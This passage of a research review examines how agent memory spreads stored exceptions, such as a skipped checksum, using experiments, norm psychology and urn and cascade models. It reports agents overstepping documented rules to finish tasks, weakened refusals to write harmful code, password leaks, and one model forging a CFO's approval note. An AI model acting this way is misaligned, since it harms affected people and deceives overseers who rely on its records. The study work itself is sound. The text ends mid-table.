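Notes were usually worse, and far worse for the broken safeguards. Only Sonnet 4.6 hid more defects with transcripts than without memory. We can conclude little from Fable 5's zero for transcripts, because a safety filter ended about 91% of those sessions before the agent could act.

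In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, agents depended more on traces than on notes, but the experiments measured drops in task success, not harm. The notes in Liang and colleagues' experiments were often blunt instructions, and the software showed them to the agent before the task began. The checksum note is more like these notes.

Transcripts were also unsafe in the 47 of 200 tasks where the agent had to carry out a list of decisions marked as reviewed, one of which was wrong. In one task, a list of disability assessments marked a blind man's status as unconfirmed because the request for evidence had been sent in a format he could not read. On these batch tasks, Sonnet 4.6 acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either kind of memory, and transcripts did slightly more harm than notes for both Opus models. On the other 153 tasks, notes led Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 into unsafe actions 4 to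 20 times as often as transcripts did. Liang and colleagues cannot yet explain the difference. The word "reviewed" may already give an agent some reason not to ask, so even a weak precedent could be enough to stop it from asking, but nobody has tested this.

The experiments suggest that a note should record the task, the occasion and who gave permission, and that the software should ask the user before taking an irreversible action based on a remembered preference. The results for batch tasks suggest that better notes alone would not be enough.

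### One refund and a good rating

In the checksum case, a person granted the exception, but an agent can also make one itself and keep it because users liked the result. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B and tested it on ten requests after every ten rounds. Its behavior was stable until round 60, then suddenly became much less safe. According to the logs, the agent had refunded an unreasonable request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. It came to associate refunds with high ratings.

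This result comes closest of any in this area to showing an exception become a default from start to finish. But the evidence is thin, since it comes from ten test requests in one simulated setting, and the explanation is based on reading the logs. Rerunning the experiment without that one refund would test the explanation much better. The sudden change is still a useful contrast with the gradual decline Shao and colleagues saw when models retrained on self-generated data.

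A more controlled test used 40 constructed cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each paired a hand-made history of actions and feedback with a new request that called for something different. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and the agent offered reassurance and advised breathing deeply. The seven models gave no unsafe answers without the histories, but the average rate of unsafe answers was 71.8% with them. Telling the agents that memories were for reference only and that they must decide independently lowered the rate to 51.4%.

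*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the 40-case experiment on 11 newer models. The ranges below show the percentage of unsafe answers for ten of them.

| Field | Without memory | With memory |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 40–80 | 70–100 |
| Customer service | 0–10 | 90–100 |
| Medicine | 0 | 50–100 |
| Finance | 0–10 | 0–60 |

The eleventh model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, gave no unsafe answers in any field, with or without memory, so the effect is common but not inevitable. The sales figures are hard to reconcile with those of Shao and colleagues, who had found no unsafe answers without memory. Either the newer models behave worse on those cases or the two studies scored them differently, so the sales results are weak evidence about the effect of memory. Each field has only about ten cases, so one case moves a figure by about ten percentage points.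 This is also not an independent replication, because both studies came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and share several researchers.

Shao and colleagues also found that memory could weaken an agent's refusals. They had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and summarize its strategies, then asked it to write harmful code. It refused 99.4% of these requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them, and the share it fulfilled rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Adding the instruction to treat memories as reference raised refusals only to 66.9%. Lessons about completing tasks may have outweighed the reasons for refusing. But the comparison agent had no strategies in view, so the experiment does not rule out that any long passage about programming would have a similar effect.

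### Separating memory from a changing workload

An agent's work changes along with its memory over months of use, so memory may not be the cause of a rise in violations. *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with 1,867 emails from one mailbox at Enron, an American energy company then nearing collapse. An agent with memory committed more violations as it worked through the mailbox, but so did an agent without memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

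Their solution is to keep the test fixed and vary only the memory. They reset the agent, replay the first ℓ interactions to build up its memory, and freeze the result. They then give it the same 40 test requests, called probes, without letting it store anything new. They repeat this with a longer history every 200 interactions, and run each probe without memory as well. For a memory system a and a set of probes T, the rate of violations due to memory is

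qₐ(ℓ) = (1/|T|) Σ Uₐ(x, ℓ)

where the sum runs over the probes x in T. Uₐ is 1 only if the answer with memory is unsafe, the answer without memory is safe, and the unsafe content can be traced to a retrieved record. Otherwise it is 0.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested eight memory systems on the Enron emails and on two sets of invented correspondence, from a medical practice and a university registrar. They measured what they call temporal memory contamination, in which harmless records build up, a later request retrieves some of them, and the agent uses them unsafely. The rate of unsafe use usually rose as memory grew. On the invented sets, it reached about 30% to 50% for systems that search widely through old records. It stayed flat, often at 10% to 20%, for a system that keeps only the most recent items. The upward trend mostly remained when they shuffled the history, so what the memory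 contained mattered more than the order in which it arrived.

Many of the violations leaked one person's information to another, but some involved approvals. In one, a student asked the registrar's agent to confirm that a waiver now applied. The agent said the waiver was fully approved and cleared the student for a particular class by a particular date, copying both details from an earlier approval. In a similar case, however, a human reviewer found that the agent had made the same promise with and without memory, and that the automatic judge had flagged only the version with memory.

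The percentages are unreliable because a human reviewer confirmed only 81 of the 161 violations that the judge, a language model, had attributed to memory in an audited sample. Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that the judge's mistakes raise every rate equally and so cannot create a trend. But the judge sometimes mistook a student's own records for somebody else's, and that mistake may become more common as memory grows, since there are more such records to confuse. The Enron results are more convincing because the judge almost always agreed with the human about whether an answer was unsafe. The rates still rose, though they were only about 5% to 15%. Many of the probes had already caused trouble in a pilot run, so none of these rates estimates how often ordinary requests go wrong.

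Al-Tawaha and colleagues also blame summaries, which can merge separate facts into a new claim. One system summarized two emails about severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 as a range for European staff. The agent then told a third employee to expect £20,000. The example is persuasive, but the comparison between systems is less so, because a system that searched unsummarized text was among those whose rates rose most. Keeping the original wording therefore did not prevent the problem.

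### When routine work makes a risk look normal

In a separate experiment, Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents that work on a user's computer, with access to files and passwords. For example, a developer asks such an agent for a script to check that a service is running, and the agent saves a note on how to do it. Later, the agent follows its note and exposes a password. The researchers kept 20 probes of this kind fixed and added up to 20,000 tokens (short pieces of text) of unrelated, routine conversations with developers to the agent's memory. They planted unique strings as passwords so that a text search could detect any leak without a judge.

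In all seven combinations of model and platform, leaks became more common as the memory grew, and no agent pointed out the danger. GPT-5.4's leak rate reached 10% (two of 20 probes) on OpenClaw, a popular platform for such agents, and 30% (six of 20) on another platform called SecLaw.

Al-Tawaha and colleagues propose two explanations. In attention dilution, safety instructions lose influence as the surrounding text grows. In context normalization, routine talk about configurations and services makes handling material close to passwords seem ordinary. The conversations they added were both long and about these subjects, so the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. Testing the same amount of text about gardening would help separate them. *MemEvoBench* (2026) reports a related pattern with memories that openly describe a risky act as common. Context normalization would be harder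 to guard against, because a memory store could weaken a rule without containing any exception to it.

### Checking records before the agent answers

A memory can cause a violation only if the agent retrieves it, so software can check the retrieved records for signs of a violation before the agent writes anything. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that compares the people and details in a request with those in the retrieved records, and also uses the records' age and similarity. If it predicts a violation, the system can drop the suspect records, answer without memory or send the request for verification.

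The monitor caught 97.0% of violations in the medical correspondence and 98.4% in the registrar's. Its overall scores imply that only about half of its alarms were correct in the medical correspondence and about four in ten in the registrar's. These figures treat the unreliable judge's labels as correct. Such a monitor could still be worthwhile where a false alarm causes only a short delay.

It is less likely to catch a recorded exception. A request to restore the customer database and a note about the last restore concern the same company, database and task. The only mismatch is that the operator allowed the agent to skip the check on a different night, and the note leaves out which night that was.

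## Experiments on the pull of common practice against written rules

Suppose the company's restore log now lists 40 restores, 31 of them without a checksum, while the runbook still requires one. An agent that reads both has good evidence of what agents at this company do, but much weaker evidence of what the company allows. Social psychologists call common behavior a descriptive norm, and what others approve or require an injunctive norm. People mostly do what others approve of, so the two are easy to confuse.

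### From "this is what is done" to "this is allowed"

To conclude from the log that the company allows restores without a checksum, the agent has to assume that someone with authority over the rule saw the skipped checks, judged them against the rule and approved them. It also has to assume that the new case resembles the approved ones in whatever made the approval reasonable. Courts ask similar questions before they treat a practice as binding. An entry reading "restore completed, checksum skipped" looks the same whether the operator approved the omission, missed it, or complained about it the next day in a chat that the agent can't read. Thirty-one entries make it more likely that somebody noticed, but only if somebody reads the log.

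People do take reactions into account when they infer a rule. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, gave 200 Americans two illustrated stories. In one, a diner left a tray on a restaurant table, and in the other, a pedestrian dropped paper in the street. Each time, a stranger saw it happen. Let N mean that a norm against the act exists, V that someone violated it, and E that the stranger told the offender to put it right. Participants' average estimates followed this pattern:

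P(N | V) < P(N) and P(N | V, E) > P(N | V)

Seeing a violation made participants doubt the norm, and seeing someone enforce it restored some of their belief. If the stranger who witnessed the violation said nothing, participants believed in the norm less than they had at the start. Only about 50 people per story answered these questions, and they were judging whether a norm existed, which is already clear when a runbook states the rule. Silence counted as evidence because the story included a witness. Logs rarely show who saw a violation, so an agent that takes the lack of a recorded objection as tolerance is assuming that someone saw it.

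### Litter and signs of disapproval

Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren (1990), in *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct*, varied the evidence of common practice while the rule against littering stayed the same. In a hospital parking garage with no trash cans, they put a handbill under each car's windshield wiper and watched what 139 returning drivers did with it. When a passer-by had just dropped a handbill, 54% of drivers littered if the floor was covered in litter and 6% if it was clean. When the passer-by simply walked past, the figures were 32% and 14%.

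They then varied the number of violations by leaving 0, 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 handbills on a path in an amusement park and handing another to each of 358 visitors. On the clean path, 18% of visitors littered, compared with 10% when one handbill was on the ground and about 40% when there were eight or 16. The dip at one handbill could have been chance, but it appeared again in a larger test with 484 dormitory residents. There, 10.7% dropped a flier on a clean floor, 3.6% on a floor with a single piece of watermelon rind, and 26.7% on a floor covered with litter. Cialdini and colleagues explain that one piece of litter in a clean place draws attention to how seldom people litter there.

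The dip may not be reliable. Bergquist and colleagues repeated the work in 2021, according to FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter from an open-science teaching project. They again found that the state of the surroundings mattered, but that even one piece of litter could lead people to drop more. So it is unclear whether a single skipped checksum in a long log would remind a human reader of the rule or weaken it, as dozens probably would.

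Cialdini and colleagues ran another experiment after wind blew the litter in the garage into a neat line against a wall and almost nobody added to it. They guessed that people held back because the litter looked as if someone had swept it up. They tested this on 127 visitors, with the same amount of litter either scattered or swept into three piles. After seeing someone drop a handbill, 45% of visitors littered when the litter was scattered and 18% when it was in piles. Among visitors who didn't see this, the piles made little difference (33% and 29%).

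Both conditions showed the same evidence of past violations, but the piles of litter also showed that someone had objected. A log that lists skipped checks but omits the operator's complaint about them is like the scattered litter.

A rule can also have little effect if nobody is thinking about it. In a library parking lot, 10% of drivers dropped a handbill that asked them not to litter, while 25% dropped one about visiting an art museum. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Kallgren, Reno and Cialdini, 2000) reports later experiments with 552 adults, in which people followed the rule against littering only when something had drawn their attention to it.

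These studies provide limited evidence about written rules. Only the library experiment put the rule in writing, and it did not vary the litter. Cialdini and colleagues also could not check what people were thinking about, so the watermelon rind may have reminded residents of the rule itself rather than of how few people broke it.

### When practice and approval conflict

In *Do the Right Thing*, Bicchieri and Xiao (2009) studied conflict between common practice and what people think is right. They used the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide a sum of money with another who has no say. They shifted players' expectations about what others did, and about what others thought right, toward either selfishness or fairness. When the two conflicted, players' choices followed what they expected others to do. Once the analysis accounted for those expectations, players' beliefs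 about what others thought right had no significant effect.

This seems to contradict the experiment with swept litter, where a sign of disapproval outweighed common practice. The difference may be that sweeping takes work, so the piles showed that somebody had acted on their disapproval, while stating an opinion about sharing takes no effort. If so, a runbook line that nobody enforces is more like the opinion than the sweeping. But no one in the dictator game had authority to impose fairness, so the result may understate the influence of a real rule.

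### Traditions that outlast their founders

The people and agents who began skipping checksums may be gone by the time a new agent reads the log. Psychologists have studied how long a practice lasts after the people who began it leave, by starting one in a small group and replacing the members one at a time.

*Norm change over subject generations as a function of arbitrariness* (MacNeil and Sherif, 1976) describes an experiment that Jacobs and Campbell published in 1961. It used an illusion in which a fixed point of light in a dark room seems to move. People left to themselves said it moved about 4 inches. Confederates posing as participants said 15 or 16 inches, then left one by one as newcomers arrived. Exaggerated estimates persisted for several rounds of replacement after the last confederate left, but in every version they fell steeply toward 4 inches, as each newcomer guessed a little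 lower than the people he had learned from.

In their own version, MacNeil and Sherif had confederates teach a range of either 9 to 15 inches or 15 to 21 inches, while groups without confederates settled on 2 to 8 inches. The groups then went through eight more rounds without confederates. The further a range was from what newcomers saw for themselves, the less they conformed to it. Both traditions lasted better than the one from 1961, and MacNeil and Sherif attribute this to the wider range of answers the new traditions allowed. They ran only two groups for each range.

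The task in a 1971 study by Weick and Gilfillan, which MacNeil and Sherif also describe, is closer to following a procedure. Three players who could not communicate each chose a number from 0 to 10, trying to make the three add up to a target. The experimenters assigned each group an easy or a difficult procedure and told every newcomer what it was. Groups given an easy procedure kept it unchanged over 11 generations of players, although other procedures would have been just as easy. Groups given a difficult one had switched to something easier by the fourth generation.

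Skipping the checksum is easier, so on this analogy the workaround would last and the written rule would fall out of use. But agents don't tire of laborious steps as people do, so something else would have to favor the shortcut, such as an admission rule based only on whether the restore worked.

How people present a practice may matter too. Zucker (1977), in *The Role of Institutionalization in Cultural Persistence*, found that more institutionalized practices stayed more uniform from one generation to the next, lasted better and were harder to change. The two defining features of an institutional practice, according to Zucker (1987), are that people experience it as a rule and that it belongs to a formal structure that does not depend on particular people or situations. A log entry giving the operator's name and the date of the outage has neither feature. The checksum note reads like a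 rule, and copying it into the runbook also makes it part of a formal structure. In a human organization, each of these rewrites would probably make the exception more durable. Zucker's result can't show whether language models respond to this difference.

### When practice is the better guide

Departing from a written rule is sometimes right. Cialdini and colleagues note that copying what most others do usually leads to a good choice with little effort. MacNeil and Sherif add that groups pass on norms shaped by past conditions, which may since have changed. Before the Second World War, for example, American enlisted men addressed officers in the third person ("Does the lieutenant want his coffee now?"), but a year into the war, after many civilians had joined, almost nobody did.

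Runbooks go out of date too. If the company shut down its checksum service two years ago and forgot to update the runbook, the 31 restores are a better guide than the written procedure. An agent that insisted on the procedure would leave the database down for no benefit.

Common practice is most trustworthy when the people following it can quickly see when it fails. Players in the number game knew right away whether they had hit the target. An agent that skips a checksum gets no such feedback, because a corrupt backup may go unnoticed for weeks. Thirty-one successful restores can still be a good reason to ask the runbook's owner to change the rule.

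### Memories that make a risk look common

*MemEvoBench*, a benchmark from April 2026, tests how models respond when their memories contain bad advice. It has 108 questions in areas such as medicine, privacy and transportation, and 83 tasks with simulated tools such as email. Each case mixes sound and misleading memories. The misleading ones are mostly accurate but omit a warning or stretch a conclusion, and sometimes several sources repeat the same bad advice. Each case has three rounds of related tasks, and the agent's response in each round goes into its memory before the next. In some runs, a simulated user also praises shortcuts and complains about caution.

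The nine models, all released before 2026, responded unsafely to about three-quarters of the first-round tasks. The judge, another language model, counted overconfident advice without caveats as unsafe, so some of these failures were mild. A few models also ran without memory, which gives a better idea of memory's effect. The table shows the percentage of unsafe responses.

| Model and tasks | No memory, round 1 | No memory, round 3 | Memory, round 1 | Memory, round 3 | Memory and biased feedback, round 3 |
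|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, questions | 50.5 | 66.7 | 85.2 | 89.8 | 94.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, questions | 42.6 | 64.8 | 84.2 | 79.6 | 84.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, questions | 27.3 | 21.2 | 67.0 | 55.0 | 80.0 |
| Qwen3-32B, tool tasks | 78.3 | 89.2 | 77.1 | 89.2 | 91.6 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B, tool tasks | 77.1 | 88.0 | 78.3 | 84.3 | 89.2 |

Memory raised the first-round rate on questions by 35 to 42 percentage points but made almost no difference on tool tasks, which are more relevant to workarounds because they came with records of past procedures. The rate for tool tasks rose between rounds even without memory, probably because the later tasks were harder. Biased feedback did more harm over time. Averaged over all nine models, it raised the third-round rate on questions from about 75% to 86%.

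The designers also looked for patterns in the responses. In one, which they call "normalized violations", the agent treats a risky act, such as driving in the emergency lane at rush hour, as normal because its memories present it as common or accepted. In another, the agent underestimates the danger because its memories contain only the occasions when a risk paid off. They also list a "persistent consent fallacy", in which an agent treats consent given once as lasting permission, an error similar to the one in the checksum note.

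The designers do not report how often either pattern occurred. The experiment also can't isolate the effect of making an act look common, because the misleading memories also contained false reassurance and personal stories, and omitted warnings. The questions used persuasion techniques, including appeals to what other people do, so even the models without memory were exposed to some of this pressure. "Normalized violations" is a plausible reading of the responses, but nobody has tested it separately.

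Telling the models to evaluate their memories critically lowered the average first-round rate on questions from 76.2% to 55.5%, but had little effect on tool tasks. A tool for correcting bad memories helped more. With it, Gemini 2.5 Pro's first-round rate on questions fell from 67% to 19%, though the model could also search the web when answering questions, which may account for much of the drop.

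### Breaking a rule after reading it

An agent might break a written rule because it never saw the rule. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 97 workplace scenarios where an agent could finish its task only by breaking a rule. In one version the rule appeared in an internal document that the task pointed to, and in another the user stated it. Each version ran with and without "persistence". With persistence, the agent had instructions to see the task through, and the software sent it back to work up to six times if it stopped early.

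Averaged over 12 open models, agents broke 32.2% of the rules in documents and 4.7% of those stated by the user. With persistence, the rates rose to 43.6% and 8.5%. The models varied widely. With persistence, GLM 5.3 broke 1.0% of the rules in documents and gpt-oss-120b broke 89.7%.

Almost none of this happened because agents hadn't seen the rule. In 99.1% of the 1,016 violations of document rules with persistence, the rule had appeared in the output of a tool that the agent used. Lee and colleagues had a language model examine 98 violations by agents that had followed the same rule without persistence. In 87 of them, the agent had written the rule down before breaking it. The most common reason these agents gave for overriding a rule was the user's goal.

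In one run, a research grant payment needed two signatures and had only one. The agent noted that an exception procedure was only for re-sending payments the bank had returned, then used it anyway. When the user stated the rule, the same model refused to pay, even after six reminders.

Unfinished-Bench tests whether agents disregard written rules but does not test the influence of precedent. Its simulated workplaces contain some records of earlier work, but Lee and colleagues did not vary them. Some agents readily broke a documented rule without any record of others doing so. A study of precedent would therefore need a comparison group with no such record, to show how many violations would have happened anyway. The violation rates may also overstate how often agents break rules in ordinary use, because the agents could not ask for approval and could comply only by leaving the task unfinished.

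Some of the agents also left false records. Muse Glimmer 30B, a Meta model, had to submit a regulatory return that lacked the chief financial officer's signature. It added a false note saying that he had approved the return by email, then submitted it. A later agent that found the note would see what looks like approval, which a bare log would not show.

### The missing comparison

Neither benchmark pairs a written rule with a record of violations and varies how frequent those violations are. Liang and colleagues came closer by varying the number of past repairs in an agent's notes, but those repairs had not broken any rule.

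Such an experiment would be easy to build from the checksum case. Every agent would get the same restore task and runbook, plus records of 20 past restores. The number of those restores that skipped the checksum would vary from zero to 20, much as Cialdini and colleagues varied the number of handbills on the path. Some records would show an operator approving the omission, some an operator objecting, and some no reaction. The agent could ask for permission. If agents skipped the check more often as the count rose, even when the records showed no reaction, they would be treating common practice as permission.

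## Formal models of when a stored exception spreads

An experiment of that kind would show how an agent responds to a given set of records. But each run also adds a record that later agents can copy, and the effect over thousands of runs is hard to guess. The model below is an illustration made for this report, based on the checksum case. Its numbers are only examples because existing experiments on copying don't provide measured values.

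### A model of one store

Suppose a store holds records of similar restores, and a share x of them show a workaround that skipped the checksum. For each new restore, the agent retrieves one record at random. With probability f it copies what the record shows, and otherwise it follows the written procedure, which includes verifying the checksum. It therefore skips the checksum with probability fx.

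An admission rule then determines whether the store keeps the run. In this model, the rule admits every workaround but only a share s of correct runs. A rule based only on whether the restore finished could have this effect. An agent that verifies the checksum sometimes has to stop because the checksum service is down or the backup is corrupt. If the backup is corrupt, stopping is correct, but the rule still counts the run as a failure.

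The share of workarounds among newly stored records is then

x_new = fx / (fx + s(1 − fx))

With f = 0.9, s = 0.5 and a store where 10% of records are workarounds, 90 of the next 1,000 restores skip the checksum. All 90 enter the store, along with 455 of the 910 correct runs. Workarounds make up 90 of the 545 new records, or 16.5%, so their share of the store rises. If s is 0.95 instead, about 865 correct runs enter the store, workarounds make up 9.4% of the new records, and their share falls.

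When x is very small, the denominator is close to s, and the new share is about (f/s)x. A rare workaround therefore spreads only if f exceeds s. It stops spreading when new records contain the same share of workarounds as the store already does. Setting x_new equal to x gives

x* = (f − s) / (f(1 − s))

With f = 0.9 and s = 0.5, workarounds settle at about 89% of the store. Agents then skip the checksum in 80% of restores, so anyone judging current practice by the store would overestimate how common the workaround is. With s = 0.95, f is below the threshold and the workaround dies out.

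This is an urn model. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews a general version, in which black and white balls enter an urn one at a time and the chance that the next is black depends on the current share of black balls. The share can settle at a value if it tends to rise when below that value and fall when above it. The 89% is such a value, and the store's share moves toward it on average, whether the store began with one workaround or fifty.

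### Copying without selection

If agents always copy and the store keeps every run, f and s are both 1 and the formula reduces to x_new = x. This is the Pólya urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same color.

If one of ten records is a workaround, the next record has a one-in-ten chance of being a workaround. The expected count is then 1.1 out of 11, which is still 10%. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (Michel, 2022) notes that the share is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after each new record equals its current value.

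Individual stores still differ, because the share of workarounds in each one settles at a random value. For stores that began with one workaround and nine correct runs, these values follow a Beta(1, 9) distribution, so about 13% end up with more than 20% workarounds, and one in 512 with more than half. Pemantle (2007) remarks in *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* that people outside probability theory often need a long explanation before they accept that the limit is random. Economists who rediscovered the effect called it "lock-in".

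Copying alone therefore entrenches an exception only in the occasional store where chance favors it early. If agents sometimes follow the runbook instead of their records and the store keeps everything, the workaround's share declines. In this model, a rare exception becomes the usual practice only through selection, when the admission rule keeps workarounds more readily than correct runs.

### How long it takes

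Selection can be very slow. Suppose agents always copy (f = 1) but the store keeps only a share s of correct runs. According to a theorem that Michel cites, the color that gains more balls per draw on average eventually takes over the urn, however small its advantage. Workarounds would then eventually reach 100% for any s below 1.

Another theorem, in Pemantle's survey, gives the speed. If each draw adds a balls of the drawn color for red and b for black, the number of red balls eventually grows in proportion to the number of black balls raised to the power a/b. Here a workaround adds one record and a correct run adds s on average, so the power is 1/s. Starting from one workaround and nine correct runs, and ignoring chance, the numbers W and C of workarounds and correct runs satisfy

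W = (C/9)^(1/s)

With s = 0.5, the number of workarounds grows as the square of the number of correct runs. Workarounds make up half the store once there are 81 of each, or about 160 records. With s = 0.8, that takes 9⁵ (59,049) of each, or about 118,000 records. With s = 0.99, the total would have 96 digits. A company might therefore never see the takeover, even though it is mathematically certain. In a real store, luck in the first few runs could make the process much faster or slower than this average path.

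The delay occurs because the store keeps growing, so each new record is a smaller fraction of the total and changes the share of workarounds less. This also slows the decline of a workaround that is dying out. With f = 0.9 and s = 0.95, the average path takes about 2.5 million records to go from 10% workarounds to 5%. "Dies out" describes the long-run share, and agents would keep skipping checksums and storing new examples during the decline.

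### Superstitious learning and competency traps

Organizations had similar problems with their records long before AI agents. In *Organizational Learning*, Levitt and March (1988) define routines broadly as the rules, procedures, conventions and technologies through which an organization works. They argue that routines make "the lessons, but not the history" available to people who were not there. A new employee can follow a procedure without knowing what led someone to adopt it, and a later agent can follow the checksum note in the same way.

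Levitt and March call learning superstitious when it feels convincing but gets the link between actions and outcomes wrong. This can happen when an organization succeeds almost regardless of what it does. It then credits its success to the routines it happened to be using, and becomes committed to them largely because of early and fairly arbitrary choices. A store of successful restores could mislead agents in the same way, because backups are seldom corrupt. If the admission rule kept both kinds of run at the same rate, the result would be close to a Pólya urn, where early chance also determines the outcome.

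A competency trap works differently, because routines improve with use. An organization gets good results from an inferior procedure, so it uses it more and gets better at it. It never gains enough experience with the superior procedure to make switching worthwhile. Levitt and March give the standard typewriter keyboard as an example. They add that an inferior procedure is unlikely to last if the alternative is much better, and that an organization that learns new routines quickly is less likely to be trapped.

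Each workaround by the restore agents might leave useful details about how to restore without the checksum service, while the store gained few examples of how to handle that service's errors. Correct runs would then fail more often as workarounds became more common, so in the model s would fall as x rose instead of staying fixed. A workaround that would have disappeared while it was rare could then persist once it was common, and a temporary rise, perhaps during a long outage, might be enough to establish it.

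### Information cascades

The agents in the share model copy without judging, but careful reasoning can also lead to uniform behavior. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed this in 1992 with a model of people who choose one after another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research that followed. In the simplest version of the model, one of two actions is right, each equally likely, and everyone receives a private hint that is right with probability p, greater than one half. People can see their predecessors' actions but not their hints.

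In an information cascade, an agent's best choice is the same whatever its private information. For example, each restore agent might have a private hint about whether the checksum is still necessary. If the first two agents both have hints that it is not, both skip the check. The third agent can infer their hints from their actions, and together those hints outweigh its own, so it skips the check even if its own hint favors verifying. Its action therefore reveals nothing about its hint, so the fourth agent is in the same position, and every later agent skips the check as well.

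If the first two agents act differently, their hints cancel out and the next agent starts afresh. Even so, cascades begin early. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculate that by the twentieth decision the chance of having avoided one is below 0.1%, even with very weak hints. The probability that a cascade settles on the right action is

p² / (p² + (1 − p)²)

When hints are right 60% of the time, about 31% of cascades are wrong. The order of the hints also matters. If two hints against verifying the checksum come before two in favor, everyone skips it, but if the two in favor come first, everyone verifies it.

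If agents could see each other's hints as well as their actions, the evidence would keep accumulating and later agents would almost certainly choose correctly. This is a good reason to record why an agent skipped a check. The 31 restores without a checksum in the company's log might reflect only two independent judgments, and an agent that counted 31 judgments would be far too confident.

The theory assumes that agents receive independent hints and reason correctly about how their predecessors decided. Copies of one language model reading the same documents probably make many of the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the theory assumes. A language model reading a log may also not reason about its predecessors' decisions in this way.

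An exception can spread through a cascade without a biased admission rule, unlike in the Pólya urn, because an agent in a cascade weighs several earlier choices together, while an agent in the urn copies one at random. Franchini describes urns in which each newcomer follows the majority of a small sample. Suppose an agent retrieves three records at random and does what most of them show, and the store keeps every run. If 10% of records are workarounds, they form a majority in only 2.8% of samples, so the workaround declines. If more than half are workarounds, the workaround tends to take over. Following the majority can therefore entrench a practice that is already common, but it usually protects the rule against a lone exception. An admission rule that keeps only half of correct runs lowers the tipping point from 50% to about 22%.

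Cascades are also fragile. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that a cascade rests on so little evidence that even a modest piece of new public information can end it. A message from the runbook's owner saying that the checksum is still necessary might be enough. In the share model, the same message would have a lasting effect only if it changed how later agents used their records or which runs the store kept.

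### Notes, recent records and human correction

The share model counts only records of similar tasks, so it misses the effect that a note about one kind of work can have on another. In one test by Liang and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 always chose another poem over a user's, but it preferred the user's poem when it had a note that the user had stopped showing their knitting after feeling picked apart.

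In the model, old and new records are also equally likely to be retrieved. Levitt and March observe that organizations recall recently and frequently used routines most easily, and some agent memory systems also favor recent notes. Favoring recent records could make workarounds spread much faster. If each batch of ten new records replaced the previous ten, with f = 1 and s = 0.8, the share of workarounds would on average rise from 10% to half in about ten batches, or 100 records, instead of 118,000. A workaround below the threshold would also disappear much faster.

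Recency matters even without selection. If agents copied at random from only the latest ten records, the workaround's share could not stay at 10% forever, because eventually all ten records would be workarounds or none would. If only the newest of the ten were a workaround, it would have a 2 in 11 chance, about 18%, of spreading to all ten.

Finally, the model leaves out human review. If a reviewer checks workarounds before they enter the store and passes only a share w of them, a rare workaround spreads only if fw exceeds s. With f = 0.9 and s = 0.5, the reviewer would have to reject more than 44% of workarounds to stop the spread, so an occasional spot check would not be enough. The reviewer could also raise s by restoring correct runs that the admission rule had wrongly rejected.

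People can also intervene when they grant an exception by declaring that it is not a precedent. Levitt and March note that organizations sometimes do this, which lets them be flexible on one occasion without weakening the routine. For an agent's memory, the declaration would have to stay attached to the record or prevent the run from being stored.

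## Rules for admitting past runs to memory and skill libraries

Declaring that an exception is not a precedent has no effect on an agent's memory if the admission rule doesn't take the declaration into account. Published systems differ considerably in what they check before storing a run or a skill, but most of the checks test whether it works, which doesn't establish whether anyone allowed it.

### From Voyager to typed contracts

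Voyager, an agent from 2023 that plays the video game Minecraft, writes a short program for each new task. It runs the program in the game, judges for itself whether the task is done, and if so adds the program to its skill library. *SoK*, a survey of agent skills by Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), calls this self-verification. Agent Workflow Memory, from 2024, applies a similar idea to websites by extracting reusable routines from earlier runs. When it learns during use, a language model decides which runs succeeded. ReasoningBank, from 2025, also relies on a model to judge success, but it writes lessons from failed runs as well as successful ones.

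*Dynamic Agent Skills* (Li, 2026) reviews 124 papers on skill libraries, 103 of them from 2026. Some of the newer designs use a contract, a machine-checkable statement of what must be true before and after a skill runs. Others retest stored skills. The table is based on Li's descriptions.

| Design | What the check covers | Who or what judges | Tests after admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | Whether the new program completed its task | The agent, after running it | None |
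| ContractSkill | Whether the stated conditions hold before and after the skill runs | A program | None scheduled, though faulty parts can be repaired |
| SkillOps | Whether a skill meets its contract and fits the rest of the library | Validators and a library audit | Periodic audits that merge, repair or retire skills |
| AutoRefine | The quality of written instructions | A language model with a scoring guide | Repeats the check as the library ages |
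| PSN | Whether agents still succeed after a change to the library | Results on three recent tasks | Reverses the change if success drops by more than 20% |

Reversing a change requires a record of which version replaced which. Li calls this lineage, and notes that ordinary version control records who edited a file and when, but not which run or test justified the edit. Some systems put a new skill on trial or in quarantine before fully accepting it, and demote it later if it performs badly.

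Most of these checks would probably admit a skill that restores the database without a checksum, because the database comes back. A contract could stop it, but only if somebody wrote the operator's approval into the conditions. Testing again may not help either, because if one backup in a hundred is corrupt, three restores without a checksum will all succeed 97% of the time. PSN's rule could even protect the workaround. If an engineer put the checksum step back while the checksum service was down, agents would have to stop, the success rate would fall, and the system would return to the version without the step.

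### Why success is an incomplete test

Suppose, for illustration, that agents attempt 1,000 tasks and 700 succeed. Agents broke a rule in 140 of the successful runs and 10 of the failed ones. The table shows which runs would enter the store under four admission rules. The process check examines how the agent did the task. It catches 80% of violations and wrongly rejects 5% of clean runs.

| Admission rule | Runs stored | Of these, broke a rule | Share |
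|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| Successes only | 700 | 140 | 20% |
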